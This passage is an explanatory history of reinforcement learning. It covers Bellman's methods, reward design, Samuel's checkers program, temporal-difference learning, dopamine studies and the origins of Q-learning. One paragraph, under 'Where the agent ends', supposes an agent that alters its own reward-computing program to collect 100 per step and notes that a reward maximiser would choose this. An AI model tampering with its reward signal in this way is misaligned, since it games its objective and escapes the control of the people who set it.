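Bellman's recurrence also gives a way to compute the values, now called value iteration. It starts with a value of 0 for every state, puts these values into the right-hand side of the optimality equation, and repeats the calculation with the results. Each round amounts to allowing the agent one more step before everything stops. With γ = 0.9, the first four rounds are:

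| Steps left | High | Low, taking first | Low, climbing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 1.90 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 2.71 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 6.88 | 4.08 | 4.88 |

Climbing becomes the better first move when three steps remain. The right choice is therefore clear by the third round, although the value of High takes 44 rounds to come within 1 per cent of 20.

Ronald Howard, who wrote his doctoral thesis on dynamic programming at MIT, published a different method, called policy iteration, in 1960. It starts with any policy, works out its values in full, and then switches to the action that looks best in each state given those values. If the first policy is to take in every state, Low is worth 10 and High is worth 20. In Low, taking gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and climbing gives 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the method switches to climbing there. Low is now worth 18, and taking would give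 only 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, so the policy stays the same and the method stops.

Policy iteration can safely stop when a round no longer improves the policy, because of the policy improvement theorem. If switching to another action once in a given state, and then returning to the old policy, gives a higher return, then making the switch every time in that state gives a return at least as high. Each round therefore produces a better policy unless the current one is already optimal. A finite MDP has only finitely many policies that always choose the same action in the same state, so policy iteration reaches an optimal policy after finitely many rounds.

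Sutton and Barto apply policy iteration to a business with two car-rental sites, each holding up to 20 cars, which gives 21 × 21 = 441 states. The manager earns $10 per rental and can move up to five cars overnight for $2 each. Starting from a policy of never moving a car, policy iteration found the best policy after four improvements. Testing every policy would be impractical even for much smaller problems, since 100 states with two actions each allow about 10³⁰ policies.

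### Discounted, total or average reward

"Maximise reward over time" can mean several things, which can lead to different behaviour. The simplest is to maximise the undiscounted total, with γ = 1. This suits episodic tasks, which are tasks that end, such as games. In Low and High, which never end, every policy has an infinite total, so the totals can't be used to compare policies.

Plain totals can also fail in tasks that end. Suppose a builder gives a robot a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at every other step. Any policy that eventually gets out earns a total of 1, so the robot has no reason to hurry, and its escape times stop improving. Giving −1 per step instead fixes this, and so does discounting. But adding 2 to each −1 reward, so that every step gives 1, would teach the robot to stay in the maze. In a discounted task that never ends, the same addition would raise every value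 by 2/(1 − γ) and change no decision.

Discounting can naturally be read as a chance that the rewards stop. An agent with γ = 0.9 chooses as it would if each step carried a 10 per cent risk of ending the process for good. Builders often pick γ for convenience, though, and the choice has side effects. If a pole-balancer gets −1 when the pole falls and γ is 0.99, a first fall after 100 steps lowers the discounted return from the start by about 0.37. A first fall after 1,000 steps lowers it by about 0.00004, so the agent has almost nothing to gain from balancing for longer.

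The third option is the average reward per step in the long run. Always taking in Low averages 1 and climbing averages 2, so climbing is better without any discount factor. The drawback is that a long-run average ignores any one-time loss, so climbing would still be better if it took a million steps without reward.

Sutton and Barto favour average reward for tasks that never end and have too many states to list in a table. They argue that discounting makes no difference to the goal in such tasks. Averaging the discounted return over all time steps counts each reward once at full weight, once multiplied by γ, once by γ² and so on. The result is the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so policies rank in the same order for every γ.

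This seems to contradict the table for Low and High, where γ = 0.4 favours taking, but the table gives returns from Low, at the moment of choice. An agent that climbs spends nearly all its life in High, where its discounted return is 3.33, while an agent that always takes has a return of only 1.67 at every step. Their argument is sound for judging an agent over its whole life, but it doesn't help a builder who cares about how the agent does from a particular starting point.

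Sutton and Barto describe an advertising example from Adobe, where Georgios Theocharous and colleagues compared two policies for choosing which offers to show visitors to two banks' websites. One policy chose the offer most likely to get a click on the current visit. The other aimed at the total number of clicks over repeated visits. The first did better on clicks per visit and the second on clicks per visitor, so which one is better depends on which measure is the goal. The researchers estimated both results from records of visits in which a random policy had chosen the offers, and did not test either policy on live customers.

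### Risk and the reward scale

An agent that maximises an expected sum is indifferent to risk in that sum. Given a choice between a certain 100 and an even chance of 250 or nothing, it takes the gamble, because the gamble's expected value is 125. A builder who wants a more cautious agent can change how amounts are converted to reward, for example by taking the square root. The certain 100 then gives a reward of 10 and the gamble an expected reward of ½ × 15.8 = 7.9, so the agent takes the certain amount.

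The scale can also make an agent reckless. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, a gambler bets on heads with a coin that lands heads 40 per cent of the time, and receives a reward of 1 for reaching $100 and nothing otherwise. A gambler with $50 does best to stake it all at once, for a 40 per cent chance of success. Betting a dollar at a time would succeed about once in 640 million attempts. If the reward were the money won, the gambler would do best not to bet at all, since each dollar staked loses 20 cents on average.

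Changing the scale works less well when rewards arrive over many steps. Taking square roots at each step gives 10 + 10 = 20 for two rewards of 100, but only 14.1 for a reward of 200 followed by nothing. The agent therefore prefers the even sequence, although both add up to 200 and neither involves any risk. To make the agent cautious about the total, the builder has to give the square root of the total as a reward at the end and include the running total in the state. In 1972 Howard and James Matheson instead changed the objective, applying an exponential utility to the sum of the rewards.

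### Where the agent ends

The builder of an MDP also decides where to draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. The boundary marks the limit of what the agent fully controls. The agent may know a great deal about what lies beyond it, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

The line between agent and environment can run in different places for the same machine. Sutton and Barto describe an office robot that collects empty drink cans. One agent in it sees only whether the battery is high or low, and chooses whether to search, wait for someone to bring a can, or recharge. Other parts of the robot steer the wheels and work the gripper. For this agent, the battery, the wheels and the steering program all belong to the environment. In driving, the actions could likewise be muscle movements, turns of the steering wheel or choices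 of destination. Lower-level actions give finer control, but the agent must make far more decisions before it learns whether a journey went well.

The mathematics defines the reward as coming from outside the agent, but in a real machine some program computes it, and the agent's actions may be able to reach that program. Suppose a third action in Low gives no reward itself but alters the program so that it gives a reward of 100 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, this action is worth 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, against 18 for climbing, so an agent that maximises reward would choose it.

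### When the agent sees only part of the state

Real sensors seldom provide a state with the Markov property. The agent gets an observation, such as a camera image, that shows only part of the situation. The same observation may therefore require different actions at different times.

In principle the agent can use its whole history of observations and actions, but this history grows without limit and never repeats, so the agent could not learn from returning to the same situation. It needs a shorter summary that predicts the future as well as the full history does. If the agent knows how the environment works, it can use a belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state. The model is then a partially observable MDP, or POMDP.

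Suppose the can-collecting robot cannot read its battery level directly and starts by assuming a 50 per cent chance that the battery is low. A warning light comes on 80 per cent of the time when the battery is low and 10 per cent of the time when it is high. If the light is on, the probability that the battery is low rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89 per cent. The robot then uses this probability as its state and updates it after each new observation.

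When states are hidden, it can be worth giving up some reward for information. Suppose the light is broken, and a search brings 2 cans if the battery is high but ends in a rescue, with a reward of −3, if it is low. If the two levels are equally likely and only the next reward counts, a search is worth −0.5, so recharging for 0 is better. If the robot can give up 0.2 for an exact reading and then search only when the battery is high, its expected reward is ½ × 2 − 0.2 = 0.8. A robot that always knew its battery level would have no reason to give up reward for the reading.

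Exact belief states need a full model and take a lot of computation when there are many hidden states, and Sutton and Barto do not recommend them as a route to AI. An agent can instead keep its last few observations and actions, which takes less computation. Two successive angles of a pole, for example, show roughly how fast it is turning. This summary may leave out useful information, and small errors in predicting the next step can become large errors in predicting the distant future. A builder can test for missing information by checking whether older observations improve the prediction of the next reward.

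### AIXI, the limiting case

Around 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked what an ideal reward maximiser would do if it knew nothing about its environment and had unlimited computing power. His answer, AIXI, considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. A program ℓ binary digits long gets a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI discards each program whose output does not match what has happened so far. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon, averaged over the remaining programs.

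If only two programs remained, one 10 binary digits long and the other 12, their weights would be in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI would act on an 80 per cent probability that the shorter one was right. AIXI needs no Markov state because it uses its whole history.

No computer can run AIXI, since there is no general method for finding out what every program will eventually output. It is useful as a definition of what practical agents approximate, but even as an ideal it has a weakness, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen language can make AIXI stick to an arbitrary policy, by giving too much weight to programs in which any departure from that policy ends all future reward. AIXI then never tries the departure that would prove those programs wrong, so exploration remains a problem even with unlimited computing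 power.

### Why the mathematics stayed apart from learning

By 1960 researchers had stated the goal exactly and had two methods for finding the best policy, but nobody fully combined these methods with trial-and-error learning for nearly thirty years. Sutton and Barto think this was probably mainly because disciplines with different aims were doing the work. The methods also seemed unsuitable for a learner, for three reasons.

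One was the need for a complete model. Value iteration and policy iteration use the probabilities p(s′, r | s, a), which a cat in a puzzle box does not have. Even someone who built the system can find them hard to obtain. In the 1990s Robert Crites, a student of Barto's, trained a controller for four simulated lifts in a ten-storey building. Barto recalls trying to write down the probabilities and finding it a formidable job, because they emerged from the interaction of passengers, buttons and lifts. The simulator could produce examples of what happened next without containing the probabilities.

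The direction of the calculation was another obstacle. In its simplest form, dynamic programming works backwards from the last step to the first, whereas a learner experiences the steps in forward order. A learner can achieve the same effect through repeated forward passes by correcting each state's value using the value of the next state, but few people saw this at the time.

The third difficulty was the amount of computation, which grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. Bellman called this the "curse of dimensionality". If each variable has ten possible values, six variables give a million states and twenty give 10²⁰, about the number of positions in backgammon. Sutton and Barto say that updating each backgammon position once, at a million positions a second, would take over a thousand years, but it would actually take about three million. This is due more to the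 size of the problem than to the method, since searching directly among policies would take even longer.

Control engineers had another reason to look for a different approach. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1991) explains that most adaptive controllers kept a system close to a path chosen in advance, because this was easier to analyse and gave more reliable results. For a walking robot, however, nobody may know the right path for each limb, even though it is easy to state the goal of moving forward without falling or damaging itself. The few adaptive methods that did maximise something were slow, because they usually estimated a model first and then recomputed the best policy from it at every step.

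The separation shows clearly in the work of Samuel and Bellman. Samuel's checkers program adjusted its score for a position towards the scores of positions that could follow, which is close to Bellman's recurrence. Yet Barto found no reference to either man in the other's publications. Minsky connected the two in 1961, but only in a footnote suggesting that dynamic programming applied where the backing-up of scores could be done by formula. Sutton and Barto suspect that this put AI researchers off dynamic programming. A decade later, a common view in AI was that dynamic programming just searched every possibility in order, which missed its main advantage of storing each result and reusing it.

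Bellman was also interested in learning. Dreyfus records that in 1951 Bellman worked at RAND on an equation that arose from learning processes. *Dynamic programming and adaptive processes* (Bellman and Kalaba, 1960) considered controllers that start with anything from complete knowledge to total ignorance and may improve with experience. But Bellman and Kalaba lacked a way to handle such controllers with little computation. If the controller's knowledge is part of the state, the number of states grows even faster, and the curse of dimensionality gets worse.

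Andreae discussed learning machines in terms of MDPs in 1969, and Witten and Paul Werbos each linked learning with dynamic programming in 1977. Sutton and Barto date the full combination of the two to 1989, when Chris Watkins described Q-learning. Q-learning can find the values 20, 18 and 17.2 for Low and High from experience alone.

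## Assigning credit when the reward comes late

A learner that works from experience alone often receives its reward long after the decisions that earned it. Minsky called the task of dividing the reward among those decisions the credit-assignment problem, a name still in use. A program that wins at chess has made a vast number of choices, some good, some bad and many that made no difference, but the win does not show which were which.

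MENACE and BOXES handled delayed rewards with rough rules that put most of the blame on the last moves before a failure. Both had to wait until a run ended to apply these rules, and they could punish a good decision made late in a run already lost.

### How much a single win can teach

In 1955 Allen Newell was designing a chess program at the RAND Corporation. In a passage that Minsky quotes, he found it "extremely doubtful whether there is enough information in 'win, lose, or draw'" about a whole game for a program to learn anything in the time available.

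Rough arithmetic supports him. A result with three possible values gives at most as much information as 1.6 yes-or-no answers. If a checkers player moves 34 times in a game, with about eight legal moves each time, describing those choices would take about 102 such answers. Luck and the other moves also make the effect of any single choice hard to see. If a certain habit raises the chance of winning from 50 to 51 per cent, a learner needs about 20,000 games with the habit and 20,000 without it before the difference is clear.

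Newell's doubt was too strong as a general rule, because a learner with few choices to make needs much less information. MENACE, which made at most four real choices in a game, learned noughts and crosses from results alone.

Newell wanted the program to break the game into parts that it could evaluate separately. It would count each goal it reached as a success and reinforce the rules that had suggested that goal's subgoals. Each reply by the opponent would test the program's predictions of the opponent's behaviour. Minsky agreed completely, and thought that many people working on randomly connected networks did not see how urgent the problem was. He argued that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit for a task works only when the decisions are largely independent.

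### Friedberg's program-writing machine

Minsky's example of failure was a machine that Richard Friedberg described in 1958. It wrote programs of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer. A typical task was to compute the logical AND of two stored bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. The machine generated a program at random, ran it and noted whether it worked. After a success, each instruction became more likely to appear at the same place in later programs.

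The machine did learn to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would predict.

One cause was that an instruction is seldom good or bad by itself. If a task needs two instructions, X and Y, in either order, the programs XY and YX work, while XX and YY fail. Each instruction appears in half of the successes at each place, so a machine that credits each place separately cannot tell working programs from failing ones. Friedberg's machine also changed only one instruction at a time. Most such changes don't affect the result, so it could spend a long series of trials on programs that all failed for the same reason. Minsky compared this to searching for a peak in a landscape of flat-topped hills, where small steps don't show which way is up.

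In a second paper, Friedberg and his colleagues changed the machine in several ways and started it off with some useful instructions. It then did only a little worse than chance. They concluded that counting successes could be a basis for a learning machine, since the versions that did so generally beat those that did not. Minsky disagreed because he thought each improvement had merely made the search more random, which would bring a machine that does worse than chance closer to chance. The team had more success when they split a problem into parts and solved these in order, but that method used no reinforcement. Minsky thought the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together.

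### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM found a way to get information from nearly every move. He had a learning program for checkers by 1955 and demonstrated it on television in February 1956. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) explains how the program worked.

The program scored a position by adding up several measures, such as mobility and control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel called this sum the scoring polynomial. The program used 16 measures at a time from a list of 38 and had to learn which ones mattered, how much, and whether each was good or bad. Samuel fixed one further measure himself, the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. He did so because this measure defined the program's goal, and with its sign reversed the program would have learned to lose its pieces.

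To choose a move, the program looked ahead, usually at least three moves, and further if a capture was pending. It scored the positions at the end of each line and worked backwards, assuming that it would pick the highest score at its own turns and the opponent would pick the lowest. For example, one move might allow replies scoring +7 and −3, and another might allow replies scoring +4 and +1. The opponent would answer the first move with −3 and the second with +1, so the program should play the second, which gives the current position a backed-up score of +1.

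Samuel's program learned from a difference he called delta. It saved its score for each position it met in play and, at its next turn, subtracted that score from the backed-up score of the new position. Suppose the earlier position scored −2, made up of +3 for mobility and −5 for control of the centre, and the new backed-up score is +1. Delta is +3, so the earlier score was too low. Mobility, which had raised that score, should have counted for more, and control of the centre, which had lowered it, should have counted for less.

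Samuel's program set the weights indirectly, using a running record of how often each measure's sign agreed with the sign of delta, expressed as a correlation between −1 and 1. If one measure had a correlation of 0.8 and another 0.2, the ratio was 4, and the first received a weight 2⁴ = 16 times as large. If a measure's correlation was negative, the program reversed the measure's sign.

Samuel recognised that the program's method was circular, since it judged its scores by comparing them with other scores from the same polynomial. He relied on the look-ahead to make the later score more trustworthy. A crude measure that cannot separate two quiet positions may still show, five moves later, that one side has lost two men.

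A game averaged 34 moves a side, and about 20 of these changed the scoring. The program therefore made about 560 corrections over 28 games, while a learner that used only the results would have made 28.

### How well it played

In his first series of tests, Samuel had two copies of the program play each other. Alpha learned during the games, while Beta kept the same polynomial throughout each game and copied Alpha's whenever Alpha won. After Alpha lost three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a bad set of weights. Alpha won 16 of the 28 games, with three wins in the first seven, then six, five and two in the next three groups of seven.

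These totals are weak evidence of the program's strength, because Beta improved along with Alpha. The opinions of people who played the program are better evidence. It played extremely poorly during the first seven games. Some fairly good amateurs who played it in the third group of seven called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it seemed to be a better-than-average player. Samuel judged the learning surprisingly fast but erratic. At least 20 different measures had the largest weight at one time or another, and two regained it with their signs reversed.

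One cause was that the program assigned credit wrongly. It ignored small deltas, so it credited positions that allowed spectacular moves but not the quiet moves that had prepared them. Samuel changed it to keep comparing with the same earlier position until delta became large enough. He also reduced the corrections after a rise in score, since the opponent might simply have blundered. In a second series of 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six, and its weights were far steadier.

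Samuel also tested a simpler method that stored whole positions with their backed-up scores. If a three-move search reached a stored position whose score already came from a three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, this version played openings well but improved little in the middle game. With two kings against one, nearly every move leads to another winning position, so the program could keep moving forever without finishing the game. To prevent this, Samuel made it reduce the size of a score slightly for each move of look-ahead, so that it would choose quick wins and slow defeats. This has the same effect as a discount factor just below 1.

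Samuel concluded that a program could learn to beat its author after eight to ten hours of play. In a later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he reported that the program had improved greatly but was "still unable to outplay checker masters", so claims that it reached the level of the best players go beyond the evidence.

### A machine that rewards itself

Minsky saw Samuel's delta as an example of a machine that supplies its own reinforcement. His general design had an extra unit, called U. It would learn, as Pavlov's dogs did, which signals from the environment usually came with a reward, and would then reward the machine when one of them appeared. This is secondary reinforcement, which Hull had described in animals. If these rewards could attach to still earlier signals, they might form a chain leading to a distant goal. A machine with realistic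 early training could eventually do without its trainer.

The unit could also score imagined situations. If the machine had a second device that predicted the results of its actions, it could compare those results before acting. Minsky suggested rewarding that device for accurate predictions, with an extra reward for novel predictions, which he thought might produce a sort of curiosity.

He warned, however, that the values of such a machine "may drift" until they no longer serve it. This could happen in a loop where a light regularly comes before a click and the click comes before the light. The machine values each signal by what follows it, so the two should be worth the same, but that could be 0, 5 or 500. Unless a reward enters from outside the loop, the machine cannot tell which value is right.

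Samuel's program had this weakness. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, points out that it never set the value of a final position to match the result of the game. Its scores only had to agree with later scores. Samuel knew that useless measures could meet this requirement. The number of squares on the board, for instance, never changes, so a program that used only this number would always have a delta of zero. Samuel kept the piece-advantage term fixed to prevent this, but Sutton notes that the other terms could still cancel it.

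Samuel found that the program sometimes got worse during long spells of self-play, and that setting its largest weight to zero helped. He thought it had been stuck at a local optimum. Sutton's alternative explanation was that its scores had become consistent with one another but had little to do with winning. A builder can check for this by comparing predictions with final results. If positions with a predicted 80 per cent chance of winning lead to wins only half the time, the predictions are inaccurate, even if they are consistent with one another.

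### The temporal-difference rule

Temporal-difference learning keeps Samuel's comparison between successive predictions and ties the last one to a real reward. Let V(s) be the agent's current estimate of the return from state s. An agent that waited for the actual return G could move its estimate a fraction α of the way towards it:

V(s) becomes V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

The return is the next reward r plus γ times the return from the next state s′, which the agent does not yet know. Putting its estimate V(s′) in place of that later return gives the TD rule:

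V(s) becomes V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The quantity in square brackets, the TD error, is positive when things turn out better than the agent predicted and negative when they turn out worse. The agent can calculate it after a single step. It needs no table of probabilities, because likely next states come up more often in its experience. The estimates stop changing on average once each equals the expected value of r + γV(s′), which is Bellman's equation for the agent's policy.

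In a chain of three states, the agent always moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C to the end, where it receives a reward of 1. All other rewards are 0, all values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1.

| After pass | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

On the first pass, only C changes, rising from 0 to 0.5, because the other steps earn no reward and lead to states whose value is still 0. On the second pass, B moves halfway from 0 to C's value of 0.5, reaching 0.25, and C moves halfway from 0.5 to 1, reaching 0.75. On the third, the same rule raises A to 0.125, B to 0.5 and C to 0.875. All three values approach the correct value of 1, and after ten passes A has reached 0.945.

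An agent that waited for the actual return would do better here, with all three values at 0.875 after the third pass. Nothing in the chain is random, so the final result gives the exact value of every state. The TD rule is also slow to pass information backwards. In a chain of 100 states, the first state's value stays at 0 until the hundredth pass. A builder can spot this because values near the reward become accurate while those far from it stay at their starting level.

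Sutton credits Ian Witten with first updating predictions of a discounted sum in this way, in a 1977 paper. Witten also sketched a proof that the predictions would settle at the right values, but left out many steps, and Sutton thinks the theorem is probably false as Witten stated it.

### Eligibility traces

Eligibility traces spread credit backward faster. Each state has a trace, a number that goes up by 1 when the agent visits the state and shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the builder chooses. After each step, the agent changes the value of every state by α times the TD error times that state's trace. States the agent visited more recently therefore tend to have larger traces and receive a larger share of the latest TD error.

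With λ = 0.5 in the chain above, the traces of A, B and C are 0.25, 0.5 and 1 when the reward arrives. The TD error is 1, so a single pass raises the three values to 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. With λ = 0, only C's value changes, as before. With λ = 1, all three values rise to 0.5, as they would if the agent had waited for the return.

The match at λ = 1 holds more generally, because the changes between successive predictions add up to the whole error. Sutton's example is a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. Forecasts of 50, 75, 60 and 80 per cent, followed by rain, give changes of +25, −15, +20 and +20. These add up to 50, the amount by which the first forecast fell short of 100. If the forecaster passes each change back in full, the total correction for each day is the same as if they had waited for Saturday, but they don't have to store the week's forecasts and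 do all the work at the end. In a long task, this can greatly reduce the memory and computing speed that the learner needs.

### The pole balancer with a critic

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, used the task that BOXES had learned and divided the learner into two parts. One, now usually called the actor, chose whether to push the cart left or right. The other, the critic, learned to predict failure. The only outside signal was −1 at a failure and 0 at every other step.

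The critic's TD error served as the actor's reward. Suppose γ is 0.95 and a push takes the cart and pole from a box with a value of −0.6 to one with a value of −0.2. The TD error is 0 + 0.95 × (−0.2) + 0.6 = 0.41, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat that push in the first box. A push that takes them from a value of −0.2 to −0.6 gives an error of −0.37. The actor therefore gets feedback at every step, even while the pole stays up and the outside signal is 0.

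This also places the blame better. BOXES gave the lowest scores to the pushes just before the fall, even if nothing could have saved the pole by then. A critic that has learned a box is nearly hopeless might give it a value of −0.95. When the pole falls, the error is only −1 + 0.95 = −0.05. Most of the blame has already gone to the earlier push that took the pole from a safe box to the nearly hopeless one.

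Barto, Sutton and Anderson ran both systems on the same simulation, with 162 boxes and 50 steps per simulated second. The actor and critic together could keep the pole up for more than 60,000 steps, or 20 minutes, before their hundredth failure, and BOXES did much worse over the same number of trials. This comparison is more useful than the results for the original BOXES, because published figures for the number of trials it needed before it could balance the pole for an hour range from about 30 to about 600. The comparison is still limited, because the researchers built both versions themselves and chose the boxes in advance. The critic improved the way credit moved between boxes, but the learner still could not generalise from one box to a similar one.

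Barto, Sutton and Watkins later explained the critic in terms of dynamic programming and showed that a rule much like the critic's can work on the same sort of problem without a model.

### When the next prediction is better than the result

An agent can learn better from its own guess about the next state than from waiting for the final result. Sutton illustrates this with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss nine times out of ten. In one game, the player reaches a new position, moves from there to the bad one, and happens to win. A learner that uses only the result rates the new position as excellent. A TD learner rates it as nearly as bad as the position it led to, which is better because the win was luck.

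Sutton tested this on a random walk along seven states, A to G. Each walk starts at D, in the middle, and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches A, which counts as 0, or G, which counts as 1. The learner must predict the chance of ending at G, which is 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6 for states B to F. He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and compared seven values of λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the learner uses only the outcome of each walk, as in supervised learning.

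In the first experiment, each learner went through its ten walks repeatedly until its predictions stopped changing. The average error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1, even though λ = 1 fits the results in the training set most closely. Chance can easily skew a sample of ten results, so a close fit to them is not the same as a good prediction of the next walk. With λ = 0, the learner settles on the predictions that would be right if each step were as likely as it was in the sample. A walk takes nine steps on average, so ten walks provide about 90 steps to learn from but only ten results. This is the problem Newell complained of in learning only from a win, loss or draw.

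In the second experiment, each learner saw its walks only once. Setting λ to about 0.3 worked best. With λ = 0, information passed back to earlier states too slowly, and λ = 1 was again the worst. Sutton also gave the first proof that a TD method settles on the correct predictions on average. The proof covers λ = 0 and requires that tasks always end, that steps are small enough, and that each state's description is independent of the others.

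The random walk suits TD learning unusually well because the current state contains everything relevant to the future. Sutton gives a case where the state leaves something out. Suppose that in the board game the player nearly always loses from the bad position, but always wins after reaching it from the new position. TD learning then gives the new position too low a value, and learning from the game's result alone would have been more accurate. In the last section's terms, the bad position is not a Markov state, and a builder would need to add the route taken to the state's description.

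TD learning also assigns credit purely by order in time, so it does not distinguish a state that helped cause a reward from one that merely came before it. It relies on repetition to separate them, since a state that only happens to precede a reward will often be followed by no reward on other occasions. In John Holland's bucket brigade, published in 1986, rules compete to act, and each winning rule passes its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it. Credit therefore moves from effects back to causes, and a rule that merely happened to act earlier gets none.

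When predictions come from a network with many adjustable connections, learning requires deciding both which moments deserve credit and which connections to change. Sutton treats these as separate problems. Backpropagation, the method by which most neural networks learn, solves the second and combines easily with TD learning. Gerald Tesauro used this combination a few years later in a backgammon program, TD-Gammon.

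### Dopamine and the TD error

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the TD error with recordings Schultz had made of single neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger that reaches large parts of the brain. An unexpected drop of fruit juice set off a short burst of firing. Once the monkey had learned that a light or sound came before the juice, the neurons fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. If the cue came but the juice did not, their firing fell below its resting rate at about the time the juice was due.

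The TD error behaves the same way. Suppose the reward is 1, γ = 1, and a cue comes without warning, so the prediction just before it is close to 0. After learning, the cue has a value of 1.

| | TD error at the cue | TD error at the usual time of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, reward arrives | 0 | 1 |
| After learning, reward arrives | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, reward does not arrive | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

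The last row is the most persuasive. Nothing happens at that moment for the neurons to respond to, so the dip must come from a prediction that includes the time of the reward. A pure pleasure signal would not explain why the neurons stop responding to the juice while the monkey still drinks it. The match is imperfect because these neurons fire only a few times a second at rest, which leaves little room to show a large negative error by firing less.

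In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the dopamine signal causes learning, which recordings alone cannot show. They used rats that already knew that one cue predicted sugar. When a second cue appears together with the first, rats normally learn little about it, because the sugar is no surprise. But when the researchers artificially activated the dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue, as they should if the activity of these neurons acts as a prediction error.

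The rule also predicts that TD errors move gradually backwards in time during learning. In the chain of three states, the only error on the first pass is 1, at the reward. On the second pass there is an error of 0.5 at the reward and another of 0.5 one step earlier. On the third, the errors on the three steps are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. For years researchers failed to find this gradual shift in dopamine. That was a gap in the evidence, although a learner with long eligibility traces would show much less of a shift. In 2022 Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues found the shift in mice, both in the activity of dopamine neurons and in the release of dopamine.

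### A rival account of dopamine

In the most serious recent challenge, published the same year, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues argued that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, rather than carrying a prediction error. In their account, an animal learns backwards from a meaningful event, such as a reward, by working out which cues came before it more often than they would by chance. If a tone came before nine in ten rewards but only one in ten randomly chosen moments, it is a good candidate for the cause. From this the animal can work out how well the tone predicts reward.

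The two accounts make the same predictions for Schultz's monkeys, so Jeong and colleagues looked for experiments where the predictions differ. In one, mice received drops of sugar water at random times without any cue. A TD learner should come to expect drops in that place, so each one should surprise it a little less. Instead, the dopamine response to the drops grew with experience. The TD account doesn't easily explain this, though a defender could reply that the mice needed time to recognise the drops as a reward.

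Namboodiri's laboratory also found that when rewards came ten times further apart, mice needed only about a tenth as many to learn what a cue meant. With a fixed α, the TD rule gives each pairing of cue and reward roughly the same effect, however far apart the pairings are.

Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues replied in 2025 with an experiment. They taught mice that a cue predicted a reward, then gave extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the original cue, and their dopamine response to it fell. When the extra rewards had their own cue, neither changed. A TD model predicted this difference, provided it had suitable states for the wait between trials, but the rival backward-looking model did not.

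That condition is the weak point of the reply, because a theorist who can choose the states after seeing the data can fit many different results. Qian and colleagues partly answered this objection by training neural networks with the TD rule and letting them form their own states, which were much like the ones the researchers had designed by hand. Their result is good evidence against the 2022 version of the rival model, but it does not explain why mice learn more from rewards that are further apart. To explain that, a TD model would need an α that rises with the time between rewards.

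## Learning good actions from experience, from small tables to neural networks

The TD rule estimates how well an agent will do under the policy it already follows. To find a better policy, the agent also has to learn what its other actions are worth. The pole balancer of 1983 did this with an actor and a critic, but no theory explained why the method worked. Chris Watkins, then at Philips Research Laboratories in England, found the theory in an old book on dynamic programming.

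### How Watkins came to Q-learning

In *Reinforcement Learning: some history*, Watkins recalls being "a thoroughly unsuccessful graduate student" at Cambridge, where he tried to formalise Jean Piaget's theories of how children's intelligence develops. In 1987 Philips sent him to a machine learning workshop in California. Bored during a talk, he asked about animal learning, and the speaker said it had "all been done". In the coffee break Sutton told him he liked the question and gave him some papers, including the one on pole balancing. Watkins read that paper again and again on the flight home.

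The small, slightly outdated Philips library still had *Applied Dynamic Programming* (1962), by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. Their methods assumed full knowledge of the decision process. Watkins wondered what a small animal living inside such a process could learn if it saw only one state at a time, and how much it would have to remember. His answer was that it would have to remember one number for each action in each state. He submitted his thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, in May 1989, with Barto as external examiner.

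### The update

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return if it takes action a in state s and makes the best choices afterwards. Suppose it takes a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then changes one entry in the table:

Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here max Q(s′, b) is the largest current estimate for any action b in the new state. This is the TD rule with the maximum from Bellman's optimality equation added.

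An agent that keeps a value for each action also doesn't need a model to choose what to do. If it knew only the values of states, it would need a model to work out where each action is likely to lead. With a Q table, it can pick the action with the largest entry for its current state.

The maximum refers to the best action in the next state, even if the agent explores and does something else. This makes the method off-policy, meaning that it learns about one policy while following another. Singh and colleagues point out that off-policy methods can therefore separate exploration from control, at least in principle. An on-policy method learns the value of what the agent does, including its exploratory mistakes.

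### Learning Low and High from experience

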